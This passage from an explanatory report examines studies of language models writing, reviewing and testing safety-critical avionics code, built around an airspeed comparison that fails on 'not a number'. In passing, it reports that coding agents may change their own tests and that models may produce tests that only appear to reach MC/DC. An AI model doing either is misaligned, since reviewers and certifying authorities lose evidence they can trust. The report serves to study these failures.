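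| 1,426 functions from open-source projects (November 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.71 | Similarity to the original | Not run |
| 825 spacecraft functions (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | 33.5% | Similarity to the original | Not run |

### Coding rules and working code

*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) tested how well five free chatbots follow the MISRA rules when writing common checksum routines in C++. A checksum is a number computed from a message so that the receiver can detect corruption. The prompt required 100% compliance with MISRA C++, but a checking tool found between 13 and 67 violations in each of the five programs, which were 52 to 69 lines long. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations, but it didn't compile.

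Each model wrote only one program, so a single line can skew these totals. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of test data. ChatGPT corrected one of the others when Umer pointed it out and asked for a fix.

*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models and MISRA C, asking each model to write two communication routines three times each. The first routine was a checksum, and 16 of the 18 files worked at the first attempt. The average number of violations per file ranged from 0.3 to 2.3, depending on the model. The second routine, which was harder, rewrites a message to contain no zero bytes, so that a zero can mark the boundary between messages.

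| Model, on the harder routine | Average violations | Working files out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0 | 1 |
| Gemini | 3.0 | 2, and the third after a correction |
| ChatGPT | 5.3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 2 |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.3 | 2 |

Claude's code had the fewest violations but failed most often, because two of its three versions put extra zeros in the output. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it named zero as the delimiter, and many programs deliberately add a zero after the encoded data to mark the end of the message. Three files and one test message per model are too few to rank the models, but they are enough to show that code with fewer violations can still be wrong.

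The totals also mix trivial violations with dangerous ones. On the harder routine, about half the violations (68 of 132) broke an advisory rule that a function should have a single exit. Programmers often leave a function early when they detect an error, so this pattern is common in the code models are trained on. Only three violations involved pointer arithmetic that could produce an invalid address and corrupt memory. ChatGPT's total includes violations in a decoder that Öztop hadn't requested. The decoder was useful for testing the encoder, but the tracing DO-178C requires would reveal that no requirement called for it.

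Code can follow every MISRA rule and still be wrong, because a rule checker doesn't compare the code with the requirement. If the requirement is to output the middle of the three airspeed readings, code that outputs the lowest is wrong, even if its types match and each function has a single exit. Correct code can also break a rule, for example the single-exit rule if a function returns early.

The rules do catch some real errors. Suppose the code stores the difference between a source and the middle value in an unsigned 16-bit variable, which can't hold negative numbers. If the source reads 139 knots and the middle value is 140, the difference is −1, which the variable stores as 65,535. After one second, the firmware flags a healthy source for a one-knot disagreement. A MISRA checker reports the signed-to-unsigned conversion that causes this. Conversions between signed and unsigned types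 were the most common violation in Umer's study, with 44 instances.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Tests and rule checks leave out much of what a colleague looks for before accepting a change. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

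The coding company Cognition built this judgement into a benchmark, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented in *Introducing FrontierCode*. An agent receives a real issue from an open-source project and works alone on a fix. Hidden tests and criteria written by maintainers then decide the grade, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

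An avionics reviewer would also apply other criteria, such as whether each piece of code traces to a requirement. No score of this kind translates directly into failures per flight hour.

Models can write much larger programs if a person keeps testing the results. Burke (2025), in *Robot builds a robot's brain*, had them write a complete control station for a small drone, about 10,000 lines, without writing any of the code himself. The station shows the drone on a map and sends it commands such as "take off" and "return". The project took him about 100 hours, compared with roughly 2,000 for a similar system that he and his students had written by hand.

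The control station ran on a small computer aboard the drone, one layer above the flight-control firmware, ArduPilot, which still kept the aircraft level and drove the motors. Burke thought the models of summer 2025 could not write something like ArduPilot, with its million lines of code, from scratch.

Much of the work was pasting error messages back into the model. As the program grew, the models lost track of how data moved between its parts, and splitting it into smaller files introduced new bugs. In one test the map didn't update, and in another the drone didn't take off when commanded. The final version took off, flew to a chosen point and returned. Burke flew it over an empty field with a manual remote control in reserve and a software limit on where it could go, and he acknowledges that he hadn't tested the code rigorously. He had built such a system before and could judge the architecture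 that the model chose. The project is therefore evidence about an expert working with a model, even though he didn't read the code line by line.

### A source that is never flagged

Some defects survive compilation, rule checks and ordinary tests. One of them can arise in the airspeed code from a single comparison, the one that decides whether a source's counter goes up or returns to zero. Written literally from the low-level requirement, it looks like this in C:

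```c
if (fabsf(reading[i] - middle) > 10.0f) {
    count[i]++;
} else {
    count[i] = 0;
}
```

Computers have a special value called "not a number" for calculations without a valid answer, such as the square root of a negative number. An airspeed calculation could plausibly produce it, because the firmware derives speed from the square root of a pressure difference, and a small sensor error on a parked aircraft can make that difference slightly negative.

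Arithmetic with "not a number" gives "not a number", and any test of whether it is greater than, less than or equal to any value is false. If source 1 sends "not a number", its difference from the middle value is also "not a number". The check for a difference of more than 10 knots is therefore false, and the counter goes back to zero. This happens in every cycle, so the firmware never flags a source that has stopped giving a speed.

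The effect on the output depends on which source fails. Suppose the code finds the middle value with the formula of minimums and maximums given earlier, using comparisons that return the second value when false. If source 1 or 2 fails, the output is one of the two good readings and everything looks normal. If source 3 fails, the output is "not a number", which makes all three differences "not a number" too, and the firmware flags nothing.

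The case that looks normal is also dangerous, because the aircraft has lost a source without anyone knowing. Suppose source 1 has failed in this way, and source 2 then ices over, reading 90 knots while source 3 correctly reads 142. The firmware outputs 90 and, a second later, flags source 3, the only working source.

Reversing the test removes part of the problem. If the code resets the counter only when the difference is 10 knots or less, and adds one otherwise, ordinary numbers give the same result as before and "not a number" counts as a disagreement. But a failure of source 3 would still spoil the output, and after one second the firmware would flag all three sources. A safer design checks that each reading is a real number within a credible range before using it. If one reading fails that check, the code has only two left, and it needs a rule for missing sources, which the original requirement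 omitted.

Some compilers have a speed option that assumes "not a number" never occurs, and when it is on they may delete even an explicit check for that value. A current model could probably explain all of this if asked about the comparison. But a non-expert has no obvious reason to ask, because the code follows the requirement and works with every normal reading.

### Four ways to generate the code

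A team can accept the model's first complete draft, and a strong model's draft is often good. GPT-5.4 passed 13 of 15 runs in the control tasks with a single submission and no self-checking tools, one fewer than with the tools. This method takes the least work and may suit a prototype. Whether the draft handles "not a number" values would depend on the wording of the prompt and on chance.

Umer and Öztop both demanded full compliance with coding rules in every prompt, so neither study can show whether the demand reduced violations. Running a rule checker and returning its messages to the model looks more promising, though the evidence from Umer is one successful correction. Rules would help only a little with the airspeed defect, because the faulty comparison is legal C. The 2023 edition of MISRA C includes a guideline against letting "not a number" arise undetected, but a tool can't always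 determine what a sensor will send.

Feedback from a simulator has the best measured gain. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it raised the average pass rate by about nine points over compiler messages alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had less room to improve, gained 4.9 points at a cost of about three cents per task. Abtahi and Azim used a similar loop for security. GPT-4-era models wrote firmware, tools fed it random inputs and analysed the code, and the models patched what the tools found. The loop fixed 92.4% of the detected vulnerabilities, which doesn't count any the tools missed. The firmware's reported worst-case execution time of 8.6 milliseconds would fit the airspeed code's 20-millisecond cycle, but it was measured in a virtual environment, and a slower case may exist.

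A simulator would expose the airspeed defect immediately if a test sent "not a number" from one source and checked for a flag one second later, but the agent or an engineer has to think of that test. A prover gives stricter feedback, because it accepts code only with a formal proof that the code meets its specification.

The team can also choose a safer language than C. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it, and Ada lets programmers declare the permitted range of a value. These features should make model-written code safer, but none of the studies above tested this by giving a model the same task in C and in a safer language. Models have probably seen much less Ada than C, which could offset some of the benefit.

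Rust would catch the airspeed defect in one version of the code but not in another. Its standard sorting function does not accept a list of ordinary floating-point numbers unless the programmer specifies how to order them, because "not a number" has no natural position. A model that found the middle value by sorting would therefore get a compiler error and have to deal with the problem. But Rust accepts the 10-knot comparison as written in C and gives the same answer, so the code would still fail to flag the faulty airspeed source.

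## Reviewing the code

The next chance to catch the faulty comparison in the airspeed code comes when somebody other than the author reads it.

At Levels A to C, DO-178C has reviewers check that the source code meets its low-level requirements, fits the software design, follows the coding standard, traces to a requirement, and is accurate and consistent. At Levels A and B, reviewers also check that the code can be tested. The airspeed comparison passes the check against its low-level requirement because the code is a literal translation of that requirement. Its fault falls under accuracy and consistency, which covers floating-point arithmetic as well as stack usage, worst-case timing and uninitialised variables. A checklist can remind a reviewer to look at the floating-point arithmetic, but the reviewer still has to know how a greater-than test behaves when a value is "not a number".

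### Formal inspection and reading speed

The most thorough kind of review is the formal inspection, which Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) lists its stages as planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. For the airspeed code, a moderator would pick three or four engineers, and the code's author would explain what it is for. Each engineer would then read the code alone. At the meeting, they would go through it together and record faults without trying to fix them. The author would then correct the faults, and the moderator would check the corrections.

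In Fagan's original data, inspections of design and code together found 82% of defects, according to *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012). *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), which draws on software inspection data, estimates that a lone inspector would catch only 20 to 40% of errors. In Weller's analysis of more than 6,000 inspections, which *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) summarises, adding a fourth person to a team of three raised the number of errors found by 29% to 108%, depending on reading speed.

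Reading speed makes a large difference. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives the results of a 1991 study by Russell, from which the last column here follows by multiplication:

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

The fastest readers went five times as fast but found only about a fifth as many errors in each 100 lines, so if the code was of similar quality, they missed most of the errors. A manager who counts errors found per hour would not notice, because that rate stayed about the same. Basili and Perricone saw errors found drop at much lower reading speeds, from 1.6 per 100 lines at 50 lines an hour to 0.6 at 200.

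The usual advice is to read 100 to 200 lines an hour, for no more than an hour or two at a time, but teams don't always follow it. The inspectors in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) and an earlier study read between 550 and 685 lines an hour. However, that count includes blank lines and comments, and the inspectors used checklists to focus on particular parts of the code.

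### More code than people can read

At 150 lines an hour, the thirty lines of airspeed code take 12 minutes to read. The trouble starts when an agent writes the rest of the software as well. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and mostly use them too. One said that a week's commits used to contain a few hundred lines and now contain 10,000 or 20,000, and that people "have started to give up" reading them. The sum shows why:

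10,000 lines ÷ 150 lines per hour ≈ 67 hours

20,000 lines ÷ 150 lines per hour ≈ 133 hours

One person would need 1.7 to 3.3 working weeks of 40 hours to read each week's code carefully once. Four inspectors would need four times as many hours in total. Reading at 750 lines an hour would cut one person's time to between 13 and 27 hours, but the reader would miss more errors, as Russell measured. The line counts are one person's recollection, and an avionics team has good reasons to write less code than a maker of coding tools. But even a tenth of that output would take one person 7 to 13 hours a week to read carefully.

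When AI increases the amount of code to review, companies can respond by having people review less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, during which its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

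The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that sells customer-support software, because users will notice many of its faults, but it would offer little reassurance about the airspeed code, whose fault doesn't appear in normal use.

### How developers review an agent's work

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. When reviewing an agent's code, 63% compare it with the requirements, 56% inspect the changed lines and 53% try to understand the approach behind them. Fewer rely on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). The low figure for other developers suggests that reviews often lack independence. A developer who directs an agent and then reviews its code alone may have caused the misunderstanding that the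 review is supposed to catch.

Among respondents, 55% find large changes that span several files hard to review, and 51% find it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 2% generally have no difficulty. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate, but 52% said they carefully review most or all of that code, so at least a fifth gave both answers. The respondents came from LinkedIn, personal referrals and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, and few of the respondents are likely to work on avionics.

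The survey also covered the actions that agents ask permission to take, such as running a command or changing a configuration file. Of the developers who carefully review most or all generated code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. The 65 respondents who work on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other respondents did.

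In avionics, an action like this can change the compiled program without changing the source code. Suppose an agent asks to adjust the build settings and turns on a speed optimization that lets the compiler delete checks for "not a number" values. A reviewer who reads only the source will still see those checks, even if the compiler has removed them from the program.

### Code that looks right

Mistakes in model-written code are hard to see partly because the code is otherwise tidy. In interviews for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 19 participants said AI tools produce valid-looking solutions with subtle bugs that simple inspection tends to miss. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, found that only a quarter read every line of AI-written code before running it. It also found that 99.1% had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle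 bug, and 78.5% had done so more than once or twice.

Most programmers could probably say the same about code from human colleagues, so the 99.1% is weak evidence that models are worse. The survey's correlations are more useful. Respondents who accepted code because it looked right also reported more subtle bugs (a fairly strong correlation of 0.66). More experienced respondents read somewhat more carefully, but that correlation was only 0.27, so experience doesn't guarantee a careful review.

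Controlled experiments can establish cause, but most of those on people study tasks related to code review rather than code review itself. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it secure. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises other experiments, which found that an AI's explanation can make people rely more on its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Making people work on the task before they saw the AI's answer reduced this effect but took more effort.

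An avionics reviewer could apply that result with little extra work. Before opening the airspeed code or the agent's summary of it, the reviewer would list what each source might send, including nothing, an old value and "not a number", and then look for each case in the code. Reading the summary first is riskier because a sentence such as "flags any source that disagrees by more than 10 knots for one second" restates the requirement and can lead the reviewer to assume the comparison is correct.

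None of these experiments measured how often people approve wrong code from a current model. The closest figure is the old estimate that a lone inspector misses 60 to 80% of errors in human-written code. Researchers have measured the miss rate more directly for models that review code.

### A trial in automotive software

Car software, like avionics, must be traceable to requirements and follow strict coding rules. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, tested a coding assistant with nine developers at AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. Its three tools are "generate", which writes a function from its signature, requirements and design diagrams, "edit", which changes existing code, and "verify", which checks code against a set of rules. Both the agent and developers can run "verify", and developers can run it on any code, so checks don't depend on the agent starting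 them.

The researchers first compared generated functions with AUMOVIO's production code, using 822 functions that they had kept out of the training data. The coding rules cover matters such as checking a pointer before using it, and the architecture rules cover how modules fit together. The table gives the average number of violations per function:

| Author of the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
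|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, with the rules in its prompt | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, also trained on selected AUMOVIO code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, the engineers' code had more violations than any model's. Zinovyeva and colleagues looked at the functions and concluded that the checker made the models' code look better than it was. The checker searches for patterns in the text of one function at a time. Generated code tends to check every pointer and limit again inside each function, which the checker counts as good practice. When an engineer leaves out a check, often because the calling function has already made it, the checker records a violation.

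Each redundant check in firmware takes up memory and adds a branch that the timing analysis has to cover. At Level A, testers also have to exercise both outcomes of each check or justify why they can't, which is awkward if the calling function makes one outcome impossible. The pattern checker wouldn't flag the 10-knot comparison unless somebody had written a rule about "not a number". The researchers didn't compile or test the functions or check them against their requirements, so the table cannot show which code was safer.

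The developers then used the assistant on their own production work for two weeks. "Verify" was the most-used tool, with four selections against three each for "generate" and "edit". Some developers ran it on code that people had written, which makes sense in a workplace where every change needs a rule check before it can be committed. A checker is also easier to fit into existing work than a generator, because a false alarm wastes a minute, while a wrong line of code may do much more harm.

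One of the nine developers said the generated code always followed the rules, five said it did most of the time, two said "sometimes" and one said "never". The survey didn't establish their reasons. Developers who know that a pattern checker can't check timing, data flow or whether the code meets the requirement have reason to distrust a good score, and the comparison with their own production code supports that distrust. Nine volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is.

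### The case for ending human review

Monperrus draws a more radical conclusion from the shortage of readers. He argues that coding agents can already do everything people want from a review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge through a team, faster and more cheaply than people can. He cites estimates that developers in large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working time on reviews. He thinks the worst arrangement is for agents to write code and people to review it, because the queue grows with the agents' output and tired reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. He would have an independent agent review each change and call in a person only if the agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

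Monperrus's claim about the queue is well supported, since much the same thing happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. The evidence about capability is weaker, because Monperrus ran no experiment and relies partly on agents resolving more than 80% of the issues in SWE-bench. METR found that maintainers would reject many changes that pass such tests.

He also cites research at Microsoft that found code reviews "do not find bugs". That research covered ordinary reviews, in which a colleague reads a change and comments on it when time allows, whereas Fagan's 82% came from trained teams following a fixed procedure. A finding that quick reviews miss deep errors could equally be a reason to review code more slowly.

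Monperrus makes an exception for high-risk changes and for "regulated code paths where a named human must bear legal accountability". Avionics firmware is both high-risk and regulated, so he would keep human approval for it. Avionics companies may still want to know whether a model could do most of the reading before a person approves the change.

### Whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes

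A reviewing model is useful only if it catches errors that the writing model missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that it often won't, because models trained on similar data tend to produce the same plausible wrong answer. Such common-cause errors can affect tests as well as reviews.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to have a second model review code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, each wrote Python programs for 116 competitive programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the program, could not run anything, and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests determined whether the returned program was correct.

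| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 of 116 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 of 116 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 of 116 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 of 116 |

Claude corrected only three of its own ten wrong programs. GPT-5.5 also corrected only three of them, so those problems may have been hard, rather than Claude having the same blind spot as writer and reviewer. GPT-5.5 corrected most of its own wrong drafts, which is evidence against the idea that a model can't find its own mistakes. A stronger reviewer did better on the same drafts. No combination of writer and reviewer produced more correct programs than Claude did without review, when 106 of its drafts were correct.

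Letting a model change the code it reviews is risky in safety-critical work. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 correct ones and repaired three. A team can avoid some of this damage by having the model only report problems and leaving the changes to somebody else, but that person then has to recognise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code to have failed its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of 31,073 comments from one commercial review tool, in which developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. A non-expert would struggle to decide which ones to reject.

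Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found more, but still only 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Planted errors also cannot fully test whether a reviewer shares the writing model's misreadings, because the writing model didn't make those errors.

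Newer models would probably find more errors in both experiments, but their mistakes may not be more independent. Song cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of over 350 models, in which the more accurate models made more similar errors. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Monperrus proposes requiring several different models to agree before a change is accepted. This would help when their errors differ, but if all of them interpret "50 cycles running" the same way, they will also agree about the loose connector, and none will refer it to a person.

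### Who answers for the result

When a model reviews code, it is unclear who is responsible for the approval. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a financial technology startup who has agents read each change, run the tests and draft a review. The engineer checks the findings, decides which are valid and posts the review under their own name. This keeps a person responsible while the agents do much of the reading. But an outsider can't tell from the approval record whether the engineer checked the agents' findings carefully or only glanced at them.

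In aviation, the company answers to the authority for the evidence it submits, including its review records. Unless the model is qualified as a tool, its review doesn't count towards independence, so its findings can only assist the human reviewer. Signing the review doesn't in itself find errors. If the authority asks why the counter goes back to zero when a reading is "not a number", the engineer who signed has to know the code well enough to answer, and ideally would have asked the same question before signing.

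### What people should read

Teams can spend their limited reading time in three ways. They can read all the code, read only the riskiest parts closely, or leave the code to tools and review the requirements and the evidence, such as test results and analysis reports. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 lines in a week and an engineer judges 1,000 of them to be critical:

| What people read | Time for one reader | How they could find the airspeed fault | What they could miss |
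|---|---|---|---|
| All the code | 67 hours | By noticing the comparison | Errors that tired or hurried readers overlook |
| The critical code | 7 hours, plus time to sort the changes | By noticing the comparison, if that code counts as critical | Dangerous changes in code that looked routine |
| Requirements and evidence | Depends on the documents | By noticing that no test sends "not a number" | Behaviour that no requirement or test covers |

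Reading all the code is the only one of these methods that gives a person a chance to see a fault nobody has anticipated, but it works only at a sensible speed. A team that claims to read all 10,000 lines in a two-day backlog session would have to read more than 600 lines an hour, which is too fast.

In avionics, reviewers can use the software levels already assigned by the safety assessment as a starting point for risk-based reading. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends adjusting reviews to risk, with independent analysis, tests by people as well as models, and checks by the code's owners for high-risk changes. DO-178C also varies review requirements by level, with objectives for source-code review starting at Level C. However, it doesn't let a team skip code in a Level A component because it looks routine. Sorting changes by risk also takes expertise, because a change that looks harmless,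 such as a longer timeout in a communications driver, could let the airspeed code keep using an old reading.

Supporters of reviewing only requirements and evidence often compare models to compilers. A practitioner interviewed by Lyu and colleagues recalled that programmers once insisted on checking compilers' machine code, and that most later stopped. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), which describes a health-care platform whose operator could not have written its code, explains that the comparison is limited because agents fill in missing intentions and may change their own tests. Even compilers are not fully trusted in aviation. One of the two objectives that Level A adds to Level B is to verify any compiler-added machine code that engineers can't trace to the source.

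Reading documents is slow as well. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the best inspection rate at about one page of 300 words an hour. If an agent writes long requirements and test reports along with the code, reviewing those documents instead of the code may save little time. It makes most sense when the documents are much shorter than the code, or when they provide much stronger evidence than a reader's opinion, such as a formal proof that the code meets a precise specification.

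A team that wants people to read all its Level A code can also have the agent write less of it. Developers interviewed for *AI-Generated Code Issues* often do this by splitting large tasks into small steps and reviewing each before going on. An engineer who inspects code for two hours a day at 150 lines an hour can cover 1,500 lines in a five-day week. That is far less than an agent can write, but several times the few hundred lines that the practitioner in the capacity calculation remembered from before.

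## Testing the code

Testers can run code and look at the result, which reviewers have to predict. A tester who thought to send "not a number" from one source could therefore find the faulty airspeed comparison without understanding it.

Under DO-178C, test cases come from the requirements. Testers choose inputs for each requirement, work out the correct output from its text, and compare that with the code's output. For the airspeed flag, a difference of 45 knots should raise the flag after 50 cycles but not after 49, and a difference of exactly 10 knots should never raise it. DO-178C also expects robustness tests, which use abnormal inputs such as a missing reading. A tester who knows floating-point arithmetic would also include "not a number".

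Engineers then measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test has run indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code with no purpose. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) explains that the simplest measure is statement coverage, which requires every executable statement to run in at least one test. DO-178C requires statement coverage at Level C. Level B adds decision coverage, in which every decision must be both true and false during testing, and Level A adds MC/DC. NASA requires 100% coverage for safety-critical code because, according to its software engineering handbook, every uncovered line is an unknown risk.

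### MC/DC on the airspeed flag

Suppose the designers have added a rule that the flag stays down while the aircraft is on the ground, where the probes give poor readings. The decision to raise the flag now joins three conditions with AND: the source differs from the middle value by more than 10 knots in this cycle, it did so in each of the previous 49 cycles, and the aircraft is airborne.

Three conditions have eight possible combinations. MC/DC requires tests in which each condition changes the result by itself. Kvalsvik (2025), in *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*, describes the strictest form, in which only one condition may vary between the two tests being compared. It needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so the minimum here is four:

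| Test | More than 10 knots off now | Also off in the previous 49 cycles | Airborne | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (45 knots) | Yes | Yes | Raised |
| 2 | No (2 knots) | Yes | Yes | Not raised |
| 3 | Yes (45 knots) | No | Yes | Not raised |
| 4 | Yes (45 knots) | Yes | No | Not raised |

Comparing test 1 with each of the others shows the effect of one condition. The remaining four combinations each have at least two false conditions, so changing a single condition leaves the flag down. These combinations therefore add nothing to the measure.

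Test 1 alone would satisfy statement coverage of the line that raises the flag, and tests 1 and 2 would satisfy decision coverage. If the programmer wrote OR in place of the second AND, a large difference would raise the flag if it had lasted 50 cycles or the aircraft was airborne. Tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 3 would fail because the flag would go up in the first cycle of a disagreement. The average benefit of MC/DC is modest. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) reports that MC/DC tests found 12.2% more bugs than branch-coverage tests did, and 14.6% more in programs with complex decisions.

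Sometimes the code makes a required test impossible. In the version shown earlier, a reading within 10 knots resets the counter. If the program checks the counter after that reset, the combination in test 2 can never occur. *EQ-Robin* (2025) addresses such cases by generating several minimal test sets, so testers can avoid an illegal input. That doesn't help with three conditions joined by AND, which have only one minimal set of four tests. The team would have to justify the gap in coverage or simplify the decision.

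### What full coverage leaves out

All four tests would pass if the programmer had typed 15 knots instead of 10, because they use differences of 45 and 2 knots. They would also pass with the "not a number" fault, because every reading in them is an ordinary number. They can't reveal that the requirement omits the case of two probes icing up together, because coverage applies only to code that exists.

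A coverage tool records only that code ran, so a test that calls an airspeed function and ignores its output adds as much coverage as one that checks it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found no strong correlation between coverage and a test suite's effectiveness once they controlled for the suite's size.

Language models have made ordinary coverage even less informative, because they achieve high coverage so easily. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared 40 combinations of model and prompt. Median line coverage was 100% for all of them, so it could not distinguish good suites from bad ones.

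MC/DC is harder to reach than decision coverage. For *Test Case Generation for Requirements in Natural Language*, Korraprolu, Pinninti and Reddy (2025) wrote 25 requirements for systems such as cars, aeroplanes and cash machines. They gave six language models only the text of each requirement, asked for exhaustive test cases, and ran the tests on hand-built working models of the systems. Across the six language models, the tests averaged 78.9% decision coverage but only 43.9% MC/DC, according to the survey *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026). On the more complex requirements, no language model got above 25% MC/DC. All six scored zero on a wing check in which each condition depended on the results of others.

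Those models were from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o generation and had one attempt with no feedback. A current coding agent can run a coverage tool, find which condition lacks a pair of tests, and add the pair. QA Systems' *C/C++ Test Automation with Claude Code and Cantata* describes a product that lets an agent use a commercial test tool this way. The old scores are therefore weak evidence of what a model with tools can do. A team doesn't need a language model for decisions in which each condition appears only once, because *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) gives a fixed procedure for them.

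More recent work focuses less on the coverage score than on whether people can trust it. Dorin (2026), in *Leveraging AI for MC/DC Unit Test Case Generation in Safety-Critical Systems*, finds that models handle unconventional code poorly and may produce tests that appear to achieve MC/DC but don't. Developers can mistake a model's confident tone for a correct result. Dorin concludes that models are reliable for this work when used with proper human supervision and conventional analysis tools. Korraprolu and colleagues measured only coverage and did not check whether the models' expected outputs were correct.

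### Knowing the right answer

A test's oracle is whatever determines its correct output. An agent can reach full MC/DC without an oracle by choosing inputs that exercise each condition and recording whatever the code returns. Those recordings can later help detect unintended changes, but they can't show that the original code was correct.

When three sources read 142, 140 and 95 knots, the middle value is easy to find. It is harder to say what the firmware should output when one source sends "not a number" and the other two disagree by 50 knots. The requirement may not specify the output, but a model asked for a complete test will still write down an expected value. *EmbC-Test* (2026), which deals with embedded C code, warns that such tests can be subtly wrong and create false confidence. *From What to How* (2026) found that models' acceptance tests covered as much code as people's, but models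 made more logical errors when they also had to decide what to test.

Without an oracle, a serious fault in a drone autopilot can go unnoticed. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. If the operator changes the altitude of the home position in flight, the drone keeps flying to its old target but uses the new altitude to check whether it has arrived. It never detects its arrival, so it circles indefinitely. The program doesn't crash or report an error, and the drone's logged speed and position look normal.

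Liang and colleagues built a system in which models propose such flaws, write simulator tests for them and read the logs. The system proposed 428 flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot. It set aside 235 because judging them required hardware the simulator lacked, such as camera mounts. It tested the other 193 and reported 147. Two experts then rejected 40 as false alarms and merged two pairs of duplicates, leaving 105 real and previously unknown flaws.

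Finding 105 flaws in mature software is a strong result, and it suggests that models can supply part of an oracle, namely the expected behavior in a particular situation. But 40 reports, more than a quarter of the total, were wrong. In some, the model treated a valid special value as an error, and in others it missed a safeguard elsewhere in the code. A non-expert who accepted every report would have changed code that already worked.

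More than half of the real flaws (57) involved the handling of command inputs. Some commands accepted "not a number" as the radius of a circular boundary, which could weaken a no-fly zone. The airspeed fault is therefore more realistic than it may look.

When testers don't know the exact answer, they can sometimes check a relation between several outputs instead, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, exchanging sources 1 and 3 should never change the middle value. With readings of "not a number", 140 and 142, the airspeed code described earlier outputs 140, but with the same readings in reverse order, it outputs "not a number". This difference exposes the fault even if nobody has decided what the right output is. The tester still has to include "not a number" among the inputs, but according to *SPARC* (2026), models with a plain prompt tend to stay on ordinary paths and miss boundary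 values and error handling.

### Tests written by a model that has seen the code

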